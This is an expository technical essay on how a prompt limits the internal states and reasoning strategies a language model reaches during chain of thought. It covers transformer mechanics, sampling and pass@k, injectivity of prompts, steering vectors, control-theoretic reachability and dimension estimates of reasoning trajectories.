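# How the prompt limits the internal states a language model reaches while reasoning

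## How a language model reasons and what its internal state is

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of it. Software picks one fragment, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Many models do better on hard questions when they first write out intermediate steps, and developers now train models to write such steps at great length. The text between the question and the final answer is called the chain of thought. The model writes it as a continuation of the prompt, which is the text the model receives at the start. How much the prompt constrains the chain of thought is an open question. A long chain of thought might reach any approach the model is capable of, or it might mostly elaborate the approach it began with.

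Much depends on mechanical detail, so it helps to follow one question all the way through.

### One question, token by token

Take the question "A box holds 12 pens. Ana buys 3 boxes and gives away 7 pens. How many pens are left?" The answer is 29.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describe the usual method, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new vocabulary item. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, and most common words have their own token. The pens question is about two dozen tokens long.

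Each token then selects a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. From here on the network is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the account of it that most later work follows. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. At any depth the residual stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Writing $x_i^{l}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, one layer does this:

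$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

FFN, the feedforward network, works on each position separately. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads running side by side. At each position a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors derived from the residual stream there. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the matches into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the values in those proportions:

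$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W_O$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. At the final question mark, one head might put most of its weight on "12" and another on "boxes". (That division of labour is made up. Finding the real one in a trained model is hard, and Elhage and colleagues confined themselves to toy models with at most two layers and no feedforward networks.)

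Because of the restriction to $j \le i$, no position takes anything from the positions to its right, so a new token at the end changes nothing that the model has already computed. The keys and values for "12" stay valid as the text grows, and serving software stores them rather than computing them again. The model's internal state at a given moment is all the activations it holds then, including these stored keys and values. As long as the text fits into the model's maximum length, the three-thousandth token of a chain of thought can attend to "12" just as directly as the first one could, though it may not make good use of it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) likewise concludes from the additive design that attention heads can recover information from another token position many layers after an earlier layer wrote it there.

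After the last layer, a further learned matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into one score $z_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, with a user-chosen temperature $\tau$:

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

Suppose the first token of the reply can only be "12" (as in "12 × 3 = 36"), with a score of 3, "Ana", with a score of 2, or "29", with a score of 1. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "12" rises to 87% and that of "29" drops below 2%. At temperature 2, the probability of "12" is 51%. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score.

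Suppose the model draws the token "12". It converts the token to a vector, passes it through every layer, stores its keys and values, and produces a distribution for the next token. This loop repeats until the model draws a special end token or reaches the length limit. Baptista and colleagues stress that greedy decoding never changes earlier tokens, and the same is true of ordinary sampling. If the model writes "12 + 3 = 15" and this is the wrong step for the problem, it can write a correction afterwards, but the wrong step stays in the text, and every later token can attend to it.

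### Where chance enters

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_t$ the tokens generated so far, and $\theta$ the model's weights, which stay the same during use. The whole process fits in two expressions:

$$s_t = F_\theta(x, y_1,\dots,y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} \sim P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The internal state $s_t$ is a fixed function of the text, and only the sampling of the next token is random. Two runs that have produced the same text are therefore in the same state, regardless of which other tokens were nearly sampled. One could delete the stored keys and values halfway through, recompute them from the text and carry on as before. Storing them saves time but adds no information beyond what the text determines.

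On real hardware this is only nearly true. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where every reply should match, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City". The replies differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the sum. On a shared server, that order depends on how many other requests the machine is handling at once. After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic to remove that dependence, all 1,000 replies were identical.

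So the mathematical description still holds, with a qualification about servers. The episode also shows that a very small change can produce a different text when two tokens have nearly equal scores. The difference may not matter, as with "Queens" and "New York City", since Queens is part of the city.

### Why writing the steps helps

A model can also answer the pens question with "29" as its first token. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang et al., 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, calls this implicit reasoning because all the reasoning happens in the activations. Studies it reviews found intermediate results inside models that reason this way. In two-step factual questions, for instance, early layers identify the entity that connects the two steps, and later layers use it to complete the inference.

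At one position, each layer can build only on results from the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can compute in sequence. Pan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a transformer of constant depth cannot solve inherently serial problems, in which the amount of computation grows with the size of the input.

Writing a step down gets around this. Once "36" is in the text, the model processes it from the first layer as an ordinary token and can use every layer to subtract 7. Some attention heads appear to specialise in using text as working memory in this way. In a counting task that the survey describes, one such head attends to "Step 4" while the model produces "Step 5".

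A meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks, which Pan and colleagues summarise, found that chain of thought produced large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. On other tasks, the gains were much smaller, and performance sometimes fell.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering. Developers typically train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward, often for a correct final answer. A common objective, which Baptista and colleagues set out for training on human preferences, also penalises the new model for differing from the original. This training changes the weights $\theta$, and so which texts are likely, but it doesn't change the generation loop. A reasoning model still generates one token at a time and cannot erase any.

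### Measuring what is inside and what comes out

Researchers often study internal states with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. They might record the residual stream at the final question mark for thousands of arithmetic questions, label each recording by whether the model went on to answer correctly, and test whether the classifier can predict the label on new questions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) warns that high accuracy shows a correlation between activations and labels but gives no evidence that the model uses the information. The probe may also have learned the task by itself. One way to check is to train it on randomised labels and measure its accuracy.

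Activation patching directly tests whether the model uses a piece of information. Researchers run the model on the pens question, and again on a version with 15 pens per box. They copy the activations at one position and layer from the second run into the first, then let the first run continue. If the multiplication now gives 45 instead of 36, those activations carried the number of pens per box. But Ferrando and colleagues note that other components sometimes compensate for an edit, which hides its effect. They also note that crude edits, such as replacing an activation with zeros or noise, can push a model away from its normal activations, so an edited state may be one that no prompt would produce.

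From the outside, the standard measure is pass@k, or coverage: the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. For a single question on which each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Researchers don't know $p$, so they usually draw $n \ge k$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of $k$ from the $n$ includes a correct one:

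$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With $p$ at 5%, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 99.4%. With $p$ at 0.1%, it is under 10%. Benchmarks average over questions, which can hide differences between them. If a model gets each of two questions right a quarter of the time, pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 is 94%. If it instead gets one right half the time and never gets the other right, pass@1 is still 25%, but pass@10 is only 50%, and more attempts won't raise it. The curve over many values of $k$ is therefore much better evidence about confinement than a single accuracy score.

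### The argument for confinement

These facts suggest a simple case for thinking that long reasoning stays close to home:

1. Every later internal state depends on the prompt and the sampled tokens.
2. The prompt gives most of the probability to a few strategies.
3. A chain of thought seldom leaves a strategy once it has begun one.
4. So longer reasoning from one prompt explores only a small part of what the model could do.

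Premise 1 follows from the architecture, but it rules out very little. Every position in a chess game depends on the opening position and the moves since, yet games can still reach a vast range of positions. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any text could follow the pens question unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. The conclusion also needs premises 2 and 3, which are empirical, and either can be true without the other. If 2 is false and 3 is true, each chain is stuck, but a fresh sample will probably be stuck somewhere else, so sampling again works better than thinking longer. If 2 is true and 3 is false, a single long chain can move away from where it started.

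A strategy here means a group of chains of thought that reach an answer by the same method. Multiplying 12 by 3 and subtracting 7 is one strategy. Adding 12 three times and then subtracting 7 is arguably another, and computing 12 + 3 − 7 is a third, which gives the wrong answer. The number of strategies depends on the rule used to sort the chains. A couple of strategies will dominate if the rule is coarse enough, but there will be hundreds if every change of wording counts as a new one. A fair test of premise 2 therefore requires choosing the rule before looking at the samples.

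Given such a rule, premise 2 fails if many chains from one prompt spread over many methods and new methods keep appearing as the sample grows. A useful summary of this spread is the effective number of strategies, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of chains using strategy $i$. Shares of 90%, 5% and 5% give about 1.5, and ten equal shares give 10. The premise also fails if quite different prompts for the same problem all lead to the same few methods, because the prompt would then not be the source of the confinement. Early hints favour the premise but don't settle it. Pan and colleagues report that minor changes to the input can substantially bias a model's answers.

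Another result bears on both premises. Baptista and colleagues cite work that sampled only the first token of the reply at random and decoded the rest greedily, which made the answers more diverse and more accurate. Evidently, the model could reach other approaches if its most likely first token was replaced with another. The first token also seems to have had a good deal of influence on which approach followed, as premise 3 would predict.

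To refute premise 3, researchers would have to show that chains of thought often drop one method and finish with another. For the premise to hold, switches must be rare over the whole chain, not just at each step. If a chain had a 1% chance of switching at each step, about 95% of chains would switch at least once in 300 steps. A chain that contains "wait, let me try another way" but then repeats the same calculation doesn't count as switching. The questions must also be ones on which the first method fails, because keeping to multiplication in the pens question is correct.

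The cleanest experiment would force the model to begin its reply badly, with "12 + 3 = 15", let it continue many times, and compare its final answers with those it gives from the question alone. If the two sets of answers converge as the chains of reasoning get longer, the beginning no longer affects the answer, and premise 3 is false for that model and that question. If they still differ however long the chains get, that is evidence for the premise.

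## Which internal states a prompt can produce

Every later internal state depends on the prompt, but how much this limits the model's reasoning depends on what "reachable" means. It could mean that some text produces exactly a given internal state, that someone who can add a few tokens can make the model output a chosen text, or that ordinary sampling produces a given approach in a realistic number of attempts. Researchers have used all three meanings, and the prompt looks very restrictive under one and barely restrictive under another.

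### Different texts give different states

An internal state is prompt-reachable if some text input produces it without any edit to the activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability 1, any two different texts within a transformer's maximum length produce different residual streams at the last position of the final layer. The map from texts to these states is therefore injective. The theorem covers transformers that start with random weights from a continuous distribution and are trained for any finite number of steps by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The result holds even though several parts of a transformer discard information. Normalisation gives the same output for a vector and its double, and attention blends many values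 into one.

The proof starts from two texts $s$ and $s'$. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the last residual stream that text $s$ produces under weights $\theta$, and let

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

The texts collide when $h(\theta)=0$. The components of the network are real-analytic functions, meaning that each equals a power series near every point, and so $h$ is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The function $\theta^2-1$, for example, is zero at two points of the line, and a random draw has no chance of hitting either. (The function $\max(0,\theta)$ is zero on half the line. It isn't real-analytic, which is why the proof needs the assumption.)

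It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights at which the two texts produce different states, and Nikolaou and colleagues build one by hand. If the last tokens differ, they switch off the layers so that only the last token's own vector and its position remain. If the last tokens match, they make one attention head attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy it to the last position. There are only finitely many pairs of texts, so the settings at which some pair produces the same state still have zero volume in total.

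Training by gradient descent doesn't move randomly initialized weights into a bad setting in any finite number of steps. Each step sends $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the training error and $\eta$ is the step size. This map is also real-analytic. It can stretch and bend the space of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region with volume into a set with none.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extended the result to an idealised version of Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, but its proof doesn't cover clipped gradients or low-precision updates, which are both common in practice. Computers also store rounded numbers, so the theorem fails for long texts. Suppose the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. The last position can then take $2^{65{,}536}$ different values.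 There are more possible texts than that once they are about 3,900 tokens long, so some of them must share a value. A search is unlikely to find such a pair, and the stored keys and values at earlier positions could still differ between the two texts.

Searches for collisions support this. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-position states of 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and code, which gave about 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states and compared the results. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model by their count, and they again found no collisions.

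The effect of coarser arithmetic depends on what is rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits and still saw no collisions. Von Strauss rounded the activations to 4 bits in Llama and Qwen models and saw a modest number, mostly in deep layers. This difference is plausible because rounding activations can directly merge two slightly different states. He also found that the distance between the hardest pairs of texts, divided by the number of tokens that differed, shrank as the texts got longer. This may be partly because longer texts usually differ in more tokens, which makes the divisor larger. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest undivided distance in GPT-2 Small rose with length for short texts and then levelled off.

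If no two texts produce the same state, the text can in principle be recovered from the state. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm SIPIT does this using the hidden states at every position of one layer. It tries candidate tokens at position 1 until one reproduces the recorded state, fixes that token and moves to position 2. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released code on 100 other prompts and also recovered all of them. Their own method, which searches among continuous vectors and picks a token only at the end, recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with more search steps and more candidate tokens. This improvement shows that most of the failures came from the limited search, not from information missing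 from the states.

Injectivity is weak evidence of confinement because it separates even prompts that differ trivially. If "Ana" is changed to "Anna" in the pens question, every text that continues the first version differs from every text that continues the second, so the two prompts lead to entirely separate sets of states, however long the model reasons. But the model would presumably answer 29 in both cases, and by the same method. Injectivity guarantees that the prompt leaves a trace in every later state, but that trace may have no effect on what the model goes on to write. A test of confinement therefore has to compare the methods or answers of two runs instead of checking whether they end in the same state.

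### Edited states that match no text

The opposite question is whether every possible state comes from some text. Researchers often edit a model's states by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs. A common way to compute the vector is to average the model's states over prompts that show some trait, then subtract the average over prompts that don't. If the edited model behaves differently, it is useful to know whether a prompt could have put it in the same state.

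Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that almost surely no prompt can produce the state that results from steering. (A map is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space.) The simplest case uses a counting argument. Texts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, so they are countable, meaning they can all be listed in a sequence. They therefore produce only countably many states in a continuous space, and Mishra and colleagues call everything else in that space a hole. A steering vector moves one text's state onto another's only if it equals the difference between them. There are only countably many such differences, so a vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution will almost surely equal none of them.

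Researchers compute real steering vectors from the model's own states, so the vectors aren't random. Mishra and colleagues reuse the proof of injectivity for them. An averaged difference between the states of two sets of prompts is itself a real-analytic function of the weights, and so is the squared distance between a steered state and any text's state. They construct weights at which this distance isn't zero, so it is zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The theorem requires at least two prompts in each set, because with one in each, the vector would be the difference between two states, and adding it to one could give exactly the other.

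Someone who chooses the steering vector on purpose can make the steered run match an ordinary run at one position, but the two runs almost surely separate at the next. A prompt could reproduce a whole steered run only if a coincidence of probability zero occurred at every step.

Mishra and colleagues tested three models, each with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, using two steering vectors and ten prompts per vector. SIPIT recovered the prompts from unedited states. On steered states it failed at the first token every time, because no token in the vocabulary came close to reproducing the state. When they made the algorithm accept the nearest token, it mostly returned the original prompt, which produced unsteered behaviour. So steering had moved the state away from the original prompt's state without bringing it nearer to that of any other prompt of the same length.

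SIPIT covers only prompts of the original length. To test longer ones, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the question. With 32 or 64 examples, the model began to show the behaviour, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. The prompt and steering therefore produced similar output through different internal states.

### Whether a text can come close

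The theorem rules out only an exact match, which was never likely. A state that no prompt can produce could still be a billionth of a unit from one that a prompt can produce, in which case the difference wouldn't affect the model's behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work. Their theorem also doesn't cover models with rounded numbers, though a 4-bit model gave similar results in their tests. The distances they measured are evidence that the prompts they tried don't come close, but there are far too many possible prompts to test them all.

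The layers themselves aren't what creates the holes. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, considered a transformer whose input vectors one may choose freely, instead of taking them from the model's fixed table of token vectors. Many models normalise the input of each layer before computing with it, so the layer has the form $g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x$, where LN is the normalisation and $f$ is the attention or feedforward computation. To reach a target $y$, one needs an $x$ with

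$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

Normalised vectors have bounded length, so the right-hand side stays within a fixed ball around the origin for every $x$. A continuous map from a ball into itself must leave some point fixed (Brouwer's fixed point theorem), and that point is the required $x$. The same holds for every layer, so for any final state, some list of input vectors produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab state that this doesn't carry over directly to prompts, since a prompt can only use vectors from the table. The restriction to discrete tokens leaves gaps, whose width has to be measured.

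Two papers tested whether edits to a model's activations can reproduce the effect of a prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained edits to imitate a prompt and measured the relative error between the edited and the prompted activations. Methods that edited every layer could match the prompted activations in some layers while using quite dissimilar vectors, so different edits can lead to nearly the same state. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) took a suffix that an optimiser had found for each of 30 prompts to Gemma-2-2B, measured how the suffix changed the activations, and added that change back as a vector with the suffix removed. A single vector averaged over all 30 prompts reproduced the behaviour in 67% of cases, and in 80% at double strength.

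This shows that an edit can capture much of what a text does. The paper also treats it as support for an equivalence between suffix and vector, but the vector came from a text, and success here means only the same behaviour, which many different states could produce. Neither experiment establishes that an arbitrary steered state is near a state that a prompt can reach.

### Adding tokens to control the output

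Most users care about what a model writes, not about its activations. Control theory, which studies how inputs drive a system, offers a definition of reach in terms of output. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) divides the input into a fixed imposed text $x_0$ and a control input $u$ of at most $k$ tokens, placed before it. With greedy decoding, an output is reachable from $x_0$ if some choice of $u$ makes the model produce it. These outputs form the reachable output set. If the imposed text is the pens question followed by "The answer is", the control input "Answer every question with 15" would probably make the model produce the wrong answer 15, which would put 15 in the set.

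They also proved a limit for a single attention layer, and the idea is simple enough to follow. Let $Y_i$ be the layer's output at position $i$ of the imposed text, and let $Y_i^{\max}$ be what it would be without any control tokens. Let $g_i$ be the sum of the exponentiated match scores among the imposed tokens, which is the denominator of the attention formula. Adding $k$ control tokens with match scores $s_{ij}$ and values $v_j$ gives

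$$Y_i = \frac{g_i\,Y_i^{\max} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_{ij}}v_j}{g_i + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

Now pick a target and split $Y_i^{\max}$ into a part that points along the target and a part $Y_{i\perp}^{\max}$ at right angles to it. The control tokens have to cancel the part at right angles completely. The denominator divides both terms alike, so it drops out. If every control vector has length at most $M_u$, the value matrix stretches vectors by at most a factor $\sigma_v$, and no match score exceeds $\alpha$, then each control token contributes at most $e^{\alpha}\sigma_v M_u$. The target is therefore unreachable whenever

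$$\lVert Y_{i\perp}^{\max}\rVert > k\,\gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{e^{\alpha}\sigma_v M_u}{g_i}$$

If the part at right angles has length 6 and $\gamma_i$ is 0.5, no control input shorter than 12 tokens can work. The limit grows in proportion to $k$. Other things equal, it falls as the imposed text gets longer, because each imposed token adds a positive term to $g_i$, which lowers $\gamma_i$. Ten control tokens therefore have less influence over a long text than over a short one. The theorem covers only one attention layer, without the feedforward network, the residual stream or any further layers, so it doesn't establish that a long chain of thought becomes ever harder to redirect. It can also only prove that a target is out of reach, so a target that passes the test may still be unreachable.

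Bhargava and colleagues tested whole models on 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia. For each passage, they used optimisation algorithms to search for up to 10 added tokens that would make the true next token the model's top choice. The search succeeded over 97% of the time in Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. It succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was one of the model's own 75 most likely next tokens. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, the success rate fell to 46% in Falcon-7b, although a few of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four or fewer added tokens.

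The 97% figure needs some care because the true next token of a Wikipedia sentence is often already a likely one, and the experiment steered only one token under greedy decoding, with no reasoning in between. However, all of these percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't show that no control input exists. Some tokens could still be impossible to produce. A token's score measures how well the final residual stream matches that token's vector in the output matrix, and if that vector lies in the middle of the others, some other token will always score higher. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) mentions this problem, known as the softmax bottleneck, but cites evidence that models can probably predict every token in practice.

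This early work used models that predate training for long reasoning, and Bhargava and colleagues list the control of chains of thought as an open problem. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review, still presents the same definitions and linear bound. The most substantial successor is a toolkit that Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues present in *GenCtrl* (2026). They sample requests of the kind a user might make, rather than searching for the best possible input, and count an outcome as controllable if such requests reach it from nearly all initial conversations.

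Under this definition, models appear to follow requests much less reliably. In one task, Cheng and colleagues asked three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters for a story with a given degree of formality, and after each attempt told the model the requested and achieved values. Without examples in the request, none of the models could cover the full range of formality within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it, but SmolLM3-3B didn't. The models often overshot despite the feedback. Larger models did better, but in a test with no examples and one turn, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random values unrelated to the request would miss by 0.33 on average.

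The findings of 2023 and 2026 don't conflict, since an optimiser can find ten tokens that force a given word even though a sensible request for a given style often falls short. The gap between what some input can do and what likely inputs do is even wider for reasoning, because the model itself writes the tokens that steer it. Suppose ten particular tokens would switch the model to the right method, and it would write each of them with probability 1 in 100,000. The chance that it writes all ten is $10^{-50}$, so the model almost certainly won't reach the right method unaided, even though the method is reachable in the control theory sense.

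### Reach as a probability

Softmax gives every token some probability, so sampling could in principle produce any text after any prompt, except text containing tokens whose probability is so low that the computer rounds it to zero. If "reachable" means "possible", the claim that a prompt confines a model to certain internal states is false for every prompt and every model, and no experiment is needed to show this.

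Under greedy decoding, though, each prompt can produce only one chain. Which chains are possible therefore depends on a single number that the user can set, which is another reason not to put much weight on mere possibility.

A useful definition counts attempts. The probable reach of a starting point is the set of outcomes that sampling from it finds with a stated probability in a stated number of attempts. The pass@k formula applies to strategies as it does to correct answers, so one with probability $p$ per attempt appears within $n$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Setting this to at least $c$ and solving for $n$ gives

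$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If $c$ is 95%, a strategy with probability 0.05 needs 59 attempts, and one with probability 0.001 needs 2,995. At 10,000 tokens per chain of thought, the first takes about 600,000 tokens and the second about 30 million. With a budget of 64 attempts, the first strategy would appear at least once 96% of the time and the second 6%, so only the first is within probable reach, though both are possible.

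Temperature also affects which internal states a prompt can produce. In the pens example, the model started its reply with "29" with a probability of 9% at temperature 1 and 1.6% at temperature 0.5. It never starts that way under greedy decoding, and a 95% chance of seeing that start at least once takes 32 attempts at temperature 1 and 188 at temperature 0.5.

The probability $p$ of a strategy is the total probability of all the chains of thought that follow it. Any particular chain of a few hundred tokens is extremely unlikely, including the one the model actually writes. A model can also follow a strategy and still get the wrong answer. If a strategy has probability 0.05 and leads to the correct answer only half the time, the probability of reaching the correct answer that way is 0.025 per attempt, and it takes 119 attempts to have a 95% chance of doing so at least once.

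Absence is harder to establish than presence. If 100 attempts don't show a strategy, its probability is probably below 3%, which still leaves room for a strategy that would turn up within a thousand attempts. To catch every strategy in a list takes more samples than to catch one, because each is a separate chance to miss. Cheng and colleagues give a bound for this. To see all outcomes that have probability at least $p$, out of $N$ possible ones, with a failure probability of at most $\delta$, it suffices to draw

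$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

samples. For ten strategies, $p=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, that makes 104. For $p=0.001$ it makes 5,296. With $N=1$ the formula gives the 59 and the 2,995 again.

The confinement claim can be tested only as a claim of degree, that a starting point makes some strategies so improbable that a realistic number of attempts won't find them, even though the model can carry them out. The claim is trivially true if it concerns exact states, since no two prompts share one, and trivially false if it concerns which texts are possible, since no prompt rules out any text. The condition that the model can carry out the strategy separates confinement from a lack of ability, and checking it requires a second starting point. Suppose a strategy has probability 0.001 under one wording of a problem and 0.05 under another. The model is equally capable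 in both cases, but a 95% chance of finding the strategy takes 2,995 attempts under the first wording and 59 under the second. If the probability is just as low under every wording anyone tries, the prompt probably isn't the cause. Testing for confinement therefore requires both measuring coverage under repeated sampling and changing the starting point.

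## Whether reasoning stays in one region of the model's state space

Repeated sampling uses a model's written output to test whether its reasoning stays in one region of the state space. Researchers have also tested this by recording the model's internal states during a chain of thought and measuring which part of the space they occupy.

"Region" has at least three measurable meanings in this work. It can be a low-dimensional surface, on which a few numbers locate a state; a cluster of states that a classifier can tell apart from the others; or a regime, a stretch of reasoning during which one rule predicts each state from the one before. None of these definitions involves the prompt, so showing that the states stay in a region doesn't by itself show that the prompt determines which one.

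The full internal state is too large to compare directly, since it includes the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens. Researchers therefore record only the residual stream at the newest position, usually in one layer at a time, and treat the sequence of vectors as the trajectory. Some record it at every token, others at every tenth token, at the end of each sentence, or just before a new reasoning step. A 40-token answer to the pens question would give 40 states if recorded at every token, and perhaps two or three if recorded just before each new reasoning step.

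### Low-dimensional surfaces

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, claim that reasoning collapses onto surfaces with very few dimensions, called manifolds. They tested four families of models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on questions from the miscellaneous part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each model answered each question once at temperature 0.7, and the researchers recorded its internal state in every layer at every generated token. The estimated dimension of these states fell in deeper layers, in many cases to below ten, although each state is typically a vector of thousands of numbers.

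One can estimate the dimension of a set of points by counting neighbours. On a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it quadruples the number, and in $d$ dimensions it multiplies it by $2^d$. If $N(r)$ is the number of states within distance $r$ of a given state, then

$$d \approx \frac{\ln\big(N(2r)/N(r)\big)}{\ln 2}$$

If doubling the radius around a state gave eight times as many neighbours, the dimension would be three. Ma and colleagues use a refinement of this method, in which they take only the 20 nearest neighbours of each state, account for the distances among those neighbours, and average the result over the trajectory.

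A region can have a low dimension and still be large. A curve, for example, has one dimension no matter how far it extends. Ma and colleagues also measured information volume, which increases as the states spread out. In every model, it rose with depth while the dimension fell.

The surface's dimension doesn't determine its location either. Both measures depend only on how the states of one chain are arranged relative to each other, and Ma and colleagues subtract each chain's average state before computing anything. If a reworded prompt moved the whole trajectory to a distant part of the space without changing its shape, neither number would change. So we can't conclude from these measurements that the prompt determines the region.

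One of their experiments varied the input by adding question types one at a time, up to 13, and the estimated dimension rose. Pooling states from separate surfaces would produce such a rise. But their methods section describes computing a dimension for each prompt and then combining the results, and the combined figure would also rise if the later questions led to more complicated reasoning chains.

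The controls don't help much either. Ma and colleagues report that the compact surfaces did not appear when they shuffled the order of tokens in each trajectory, used prompts with little structure, or cut the trajectories short, but they give no figures. Both formulas treat the states as an unordered set, so shuffling recorded states can't change the result. The shuffling control could only have had an effect if they shuffled the text and ran the model on it again.

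### Few points and long paths

A trajectory can look low-dimensional without being confined, because it contains few states. 300 states span at most 299 dimensions after their average is subtracted, even if each state has 4,096 numbers. Estimates based on counting neighbours within a radius become unreliable at even lower dimensions. In a set that really has 20 dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by about a million. A few hundred states can't show that growth, so the estimates tend to be too low.

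A random walk can look low-dimensional even in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Suppose each step has the same length and an independent random direction. In so many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so by Pythagoras two states $m$ steps apart are about $\sqrt{m}$ step lengths apart. The number of states within distance $r$ therefore grows as $r^2$, and the counting rule gives a dimension of about 2. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points vary most, also makes the walk look low-dimensional. For a long walk in such a space, the $k$-th component holds about $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, so the first holds 61% and the first six hold 90%.

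The random walk has no preferred region, and each step is independent of the direction of the last. Successive states in a real trajectory depend systematically on the text, so it isn't a random walk, but an estimate below ten still doesn't show that anything confines the states to one region.

Length also distorts these measurements, as Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, demonstrate. They compared six reasoning models with matched models that had no reasoning training. The problems came from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once), with 500 of each. They ran every problem five times and recorded the state at every tenth token in five layers. Their main measure is directness, the straight-line distance from the first state to the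 last divided by the length of the path:

$$D = \frac{\lVert h_T-h_0\rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-h_{t-1}\rVert}$$

For the random walk above, the numerator grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and the denominator as $T$, so directness is about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. Harder problems lead to longer chains, so their trajectories would look less direct even if the model moved in the same way.

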